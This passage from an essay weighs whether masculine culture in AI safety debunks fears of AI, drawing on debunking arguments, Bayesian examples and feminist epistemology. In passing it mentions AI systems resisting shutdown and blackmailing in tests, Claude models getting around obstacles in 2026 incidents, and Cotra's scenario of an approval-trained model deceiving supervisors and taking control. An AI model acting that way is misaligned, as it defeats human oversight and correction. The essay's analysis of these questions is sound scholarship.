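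Researchers would also need to know whether the dominance attitudes or the fear of AI came first. They could survey computer science students at the start of their degrees, before most had read much about AI risk, and again every year. If students who scored high on dominance were more likely to become afraid of AI later, the projection claim would have its first good evidence. If the scores changed only after the fear began, the Chinese experiments would offer a better explanation. Few students would end up in AI safety, so the study would have to start with thousands, or recruit from the introductory courses and student groups where many people in the field began.

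## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Critics who try to debunk the fear of AI claim that it is unwarranted. They would still need to show this even if a long study of students found that valuing dominance made people more likely to fear AI.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or dismissing a belief only because of where it came from. People sometimes try to discredit smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany restricted smoking. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers that this history is irrelevant, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the same fallacy for tracing several movements to eugenics, joking that by this reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. Vilaça (2026) instead objects that Torres generalises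 about transhumanists from two texts by Nick Bostrom.

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis described a related habit, which he called Bulverism after an imaginary inventor. A person assumes that an opponent is wrong, then explains what led the opponent to the mistake. Andreessen does this when he attributes his opponents' fears to bitterness, and critics of AI safety do it if they explain the fear of AI by masculinity without saying why the fear is mistaken.

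Many philosophers separate the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which people test it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists later found good evidence for it. Jong and Visala note in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* that arguments from a belief's origins seem at first to confuse the two contexts.

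Every belief has causes, so having a cause can't count against it. Srinivasan (2015) observes in *The Archimedean Urge* that she believes Paris is the capital of France because someone taught her this, and that knowing where the belief came from gives her no reason to doubt it.

### Debunking arguments

Sometimes, though, learning where a belief came from is a good reason to give it up. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, imagine that Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class. Carlos then finds out that Alice gives everyone an A. He no longer has a reason to think Bob is a good student, although he has learned nothing bad about him. Philosophers call this undercutting a belief. Rebutting it would require evidence that Bob is a bad student, such as failing marks in his other classes.

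According to Bourget and Mendelovici, a reason for a belief loses its force once a person learns that the reason is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false, as with Bob, who would have got his A either way. Egeland (2022) adds in *The epistemology of debunking argumentation* that debunking arguments are generally valid in form, so whether one succeeds depends on the particular explanation of the belief.

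Applied to AI safety, the argument needs three premises:

1. A masculine culture caused people in the field to believe that AI could bring about a catastrophe.
2. The culture would have produced about as much of this belief if AI were safe.
3. No independent argument or evidence supports the belief.

The first premise has little support so far. Testimony shows masculine norms in parts of effective altruism and the Bay Area scene, but nobody has shown that those norms made anyone afraid of AI. In most surveys, women worry about AI more than men do.

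The second premise is harder to establish, because it concerns what people would have believed in different circumstances. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed when language models improved faster than they had expected. This suggests their concern depended at least partly on the state of the technology, although LeCun saw the same progress and did not become alarmed.

A critic could make both premises more plausible by dropping the word "masculine". Friends who share funders, houses and web forums may well come to share beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Gender would matter to the argument only if masculine norms made people worry regardless of the evidence.

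### A numerical example

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Suppose someone who knows nothing about expert opinion has a 10% credence that AI poses a serious danger. She then learns that experts are concerned, and she thinks their concern is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible cases, and the experts are concerned in 60% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones. They are then concerned in 60 dangerous cases and 180 safe ones. The danger is real in 60 of these 240 cases, so her credence should rise to 25%.

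Now suppose she learns that the experts' culture would have made them concerned in 60% of cases whether or not the danger was real. Experts are then concerned in 540 safe cases and 60 dangerous ones, so the danger is real in 60 cases out of 600, and her credence goes back to 10%. Less extreme assumptions give results in between.

| Effect of the culture | Experts concerned if the danger is real | Experts concerned if it is not | Resulting credence |
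|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Some concern regardless of the danger | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| As much concern either way | 60% | 60% | 10% |

Her credence falls back to its original 10% rather than to zero, because debunking the experts' concern removes their testimony as evidence but provides no evidence that AI is safe.

The critic also has to show that the culture made concern a less reliable sign of danger, not just that it made people worry. Suppose that without the culture, experts would have been concerned in 30% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, and that the culture doubled both figures, to 60% and 20%. The culture would then cause half of all the concern, but concern would still be three times as likely when the danger was real, so her credence should still be 25%.

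Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence when they belong to an insular group, but it is still evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and each expert is three times as likely to be concerned if it is. Hearing one expert's concern should raise her estimate to 25%. Hearing a second expert's concern should raise it to 50% if the two reached their views separately, but leave it at 25% if the second is only repeating the first. An outsider who hears the same warning from ten people in one social circle may therefore have little more evidence than if she had heard it from one of them.

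Arguments and experiments are a different kind of evidence, because other people can check them. Suppose a researcher finds AI systems resisting shutdown in a test, and this result is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The result should raise a 10% credence in the danger to about 18%, whatever first drew the researcher to the subject. Bourget and Mendelovici make a similar point with the example of a woman who came to believe that ripe Gala apples are red through a random cosmic event. Once she has seen enough of the apples, she has good reason to hold the belief despite its origin.

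Debunking therefore matters most to people who can't judge the technical arguments and so have to rely on experts. A computer scientist who can repeat the experiment is affected much less if the experts turn out to be unreliable.

A critic might reply that culture also affects which arguments people find convincing. This is plausible, but it applies to everyone. Srinivasan points out that debunkers rely on contested judgements about what counts as knowledge, and that their own backgrounds shaped those judgements too. A principle that discredited every judgement formed in a particular culture would also discredit those of gender scholars. Srinivasan doesn't think this answers the worry, since an argument that undermines its own premises may still have a true conclusion. But a critic can avoid the problem by identifying a particular mistake, as Thorstad tried to do with the power-seeking theorems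 without appealing to who had proved them.

### Harding and strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) offers gender scholars a better defence than the debunking claim. She argued in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that scientists are fairly good at removing values on which they differ, because those differences show up when other researchers repeat their experiments. But repeating an experiment won't expose an assumption that nearly everyone in the field shares.

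Sandra Harding proposed a stricter standard, "strong objectivity", which requires studying researchers and their society as critically as the researchers study their subject. This includes examining how they choose problems and define their concepts, which the usual account of scientific method assigns to the context of discovery and leaves unexamined. A philosopher who dismisses every question about a belief's origin as an instance of the genetic fallacy would overlook these choices.

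In her standpoint theory, Harding recommends starting research from the lives of people with less power. She took an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who argued that women do most of the work of feeding, cleaning and nursing, which frees men in powerful positions for abstract work. The better women do it, the less those men notice it as work. A sociologist who starts from the women's lives will ask who does this work and why, a question that may never occur to one who starts from the men's. Signs' *In Memoriam* recalls that Harding's central claim, that research tied to a political movement could be more objective, seemed paradoxical to the scientific establishment.

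People in AI safety commonly assume that a much more intelligent machine would gain much more power. They may be right, but people who owe their careers to being clever are not the most likely to doubt it. A researcher who started from the life of a cleaner who is smarter than her boss might ask why intelligence so often fails to bring power, and what else a machine would need, such as money, allies or legal rights. The answers would help anyone trying to predict an AI takeover. They might be reassuring, or they might show that a machine could gain power where the cleaner cannot, because it can copy itself and work without sleep.

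Standpoint theory doesn't determine which answer is right. In Harding's words, marginalised lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions". She expected researchers to find many of the answers by studying powerful people and institutions, which for AI would include the companies building it.

Her theory therefore supports the agenda claim much better than the debunking claim. A gender scholar can use it to explain why a field studies loss of control over AI more than deepfakes, and to argue for different priorities, without refuting any prediction about AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) presents its criticism partly as a dispute about priorities in which one side receives "outsized resources". It also objects that predictions of superintelligence assume that technology inevitably advances. People can assess this second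 objection without knowing who makes the predictions.

### Objections to standpoint theory

One objection to standpoint theory is that women have no single standpoint, since a rich woman and her cleaner may see the world differently. Harding agreed, and wanted research to start from many lives, including lives that conflict. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, the philosopher Alison Wylie describes wide agreement that the theory must not treat social groups as having fixed natures or assume that oppressed people automatically know better.

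Harding argued that people have to work to reach a standpoint. She wrote that female feminists are "made, not born", and that men could and should reach a feminist standpoint too. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to use against AI safety, because we can no longer tell which standpoints are missing from the field by counting the men in it.

Philosophers have also raised a "bias paradox". If no starting point is neutral, it is unclear how anyone could tell that some are better than others. Harding rejected relativism, the idea that conflicting views can be equally valid. She compared the conflict between sexist and feminist science to the one between the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round. She argued that values that advance democracy have in practice produced less distorted beliefs than other values have. But checking this requires a way of recognising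 distorted beliefs that doesn't depend on sharing those values.

The theory also works better for some subjects than for others. Harding's most convincing examples concern how people treat one another, which the people treated worst are often well placed to notice. She extended the theory to physics and chemistry, arguing that scientists always see nature through the ideas of their society, but she gave fewer examples of discoveries made that way. AI risk raises both social and technical questions. Being poor doesn't help anyone predict whether a neural network will resist shutdown, but a warehouse worker may know a lot about whether companies ignore safety rules when they are in a hurry.

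### Longino on criticism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* treats feminist empiricism and standpoint theory as separate approaches, though they have grown closer. Helen Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) starts its empiricist account from the point that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. People with different assumptions can therefore take the same data as evidence for different conclusions. For example, the blackmail test looks like self-preservation to someone who assumes that models pursue goals, but like imitation to someone who assumes that they copy their training data.

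Longino thinks the best check on such assumptions is criticism from people who don't share them. She sets four conditions for a community in which this can work:

1. It has recognised public places for criticism.
2. Its members change their beliefs in response to criticism.
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that nobody settles a question through political or economic power or by shutting out dissent.

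The fourth condition doesn't require treating a novice's opinion like a specialist's. According to Rolin (2021), Longino's later version calls for "tempered equality".

AI safety does well on the first condition, since its web forums are open to critics. In November 2025 the founders of the AI company Mechanize published a long attack on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a member reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Members have also questioned the origins of their own beliefs. The forum's *Debunking argument* page lists a 2025 post on whether an evolutionary argument undermines longtermism.

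It is harder to judge whether members change their minds. The member who reposted the Mechanize essay wanted more empirical evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares, while one reader of the essay replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated such demands long ago. The field looks weakest on the fourth condition, because a few funders have so much influence over careers and most safety researchers don't collaborate with AI ethics researchers.

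Outsiders have a reason to put less weight on the consensus of a community that fails these conditions. In the numerical example, they would treat the experts' concern as less than three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. Failing the conditions wouldn't show that the experts' predictions are wrong, and a community could meet all four and still be mistaken. Freedman (2009) makes a related criticism in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, arguing that Longino's idea of objectivity amounts to agreement based on standards that depend on the context.

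### Explaining the critics' beliefs

The course notes *SOCI 325* quote four rules for the sociology of knowledge that David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, proposed in 1976. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, study true and false beliefs impartially, explain both by the same types of cause (symmetry), and apply their explanations to sociology itself (reflexivity).

In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor said that by symmetry he meant "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and that the rule presupposes a difference between them. Readers have often taken symmetry to mean that all beliefs are equally valid, which Bloor called a fantasy of his critics.

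If masculinity explains the fear of AI, disbelief in the danger can't simply be credited to good sense, because the people who dismiss the danger have backgrounds and interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and the founders of Mechanize run one. Some academics may distrust grand predictions because disappointed hopes have hurt their field before. In 1973, for example, a critical report led to deep cuts in British funding for AI. Researchers in AI ethics compete with safety researchers for posts and attention, and gender scholars build careers on identifying the influence of gender. Each of these explanations is about as plausible as the one from masculinity, and none of them shows whether AI is dangerous.

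Philosophers have objected that if the same types of cause lie behind every belief, nobody can explain why science makes progress. But Bloor expected social causes to work alongside other causes, which can include evidence. A sociologist might therefore find that one side in the AI dispute responds to evidence more than the other does. Safety researchers also break Bloor's rule of explaining all beliefs by the same types of cause if they attribute their own views to good arguments and their opponents' views to money.

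### Explanations that fit any outcome

Opponents of AI safety often complain that its predictions are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, Andreessen holds that claims about AI destroying humanity contain no testable hypothesis and are therefore religious speculation.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the Mechanize essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), makes the case in more detail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will develop alien goals. They treat blackmail and cheating as support for their theory, but a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its goals, because a company trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are typically human behaviour. They add that anyone can explain away kindness this way, for instance by supposing that a colleague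 who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

This is a serious criticism of one version of the argument, but other versions are easier to test. If Russell is right about the coffee robot, existing systems trained to finish tasks should sometimes get around obstacles, as Claude models did in the 2026 incidents.

Explanations that appeal to masculinity are open to the same charge. A critic can call a mostly male field masculine and, if women join, say that they have adopted masculine norms. The critic can also say that men who fear AI are projecting their wish to dominate, and that men who dismiss the danger are showing off their courage. Horváthová, in a study of newspapers, counted both alarm and scepticism as myth-making.

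The numerical example shows what is wrong with this. Evidence should make us more confident in a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. If a theory of masculinity fits a man's fear of AI and his lack of fear equally well, learning which he feels doesn't support the theory. In the same way, learning of the experts' concern didn't support the claim that AI is dangerous when their culture would have made them concerned anyway. Gender scholars can avoid the problem by making their predictions in advance.

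### Women who helped build the field

Several women helped shape AI safety, and critics who describe the field as the work of a few men leave them out. Ajeya Cotra wrote an influential report for Open Philanthropy in 2020 that estimated when AI might transform the world, partly by comparing the computing power needed to train it with that of the human brain. Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

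Gender historians have good reason to object to this neglect. The women who set up calculations on the ENIAC received little credit for decades, and Faulkner found that colleagues failed to recognize women engineers as engineers. A critic who leaves women out of an account of AI safety to call the field masculine overlooks them in the same way.

Three women in a mostly male field don't refute the composition claim, but they are a bigger problem for explanations based on male biology, such as Pinker's remark about alpha males. Male biology is unlikely to explain why Cotra expects an AI takeover. In a 2022 essay she argued that a company training a model on human approval would reward it for looking good to its supervisors, and that a capable enough model could learn to deceive them and eventually take control. Whether she is right about how training works is a question about machine learning.

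Gender scholars can reply that women often work within masculine norms, as Cohn did among the nuclear strategists. Women who disliked the norms of AI safety may have left or never joined, which would make those who stayed a selected group. This reply reasonably defends the claim about culture, provided that the critic says which norms are masculine before looking at who follows them.

It gives less support to the debunking claim, for which a critic would have to show that the norms, rather than the arguments, led these women to their conclusions. The surveys by Grace's organisation make this harder to show, since many of the researchers who saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome worked outside AI safety. The critic could answer that machine learning as a whole has a masculine culture, but that culture would also include the majority who were less worried.
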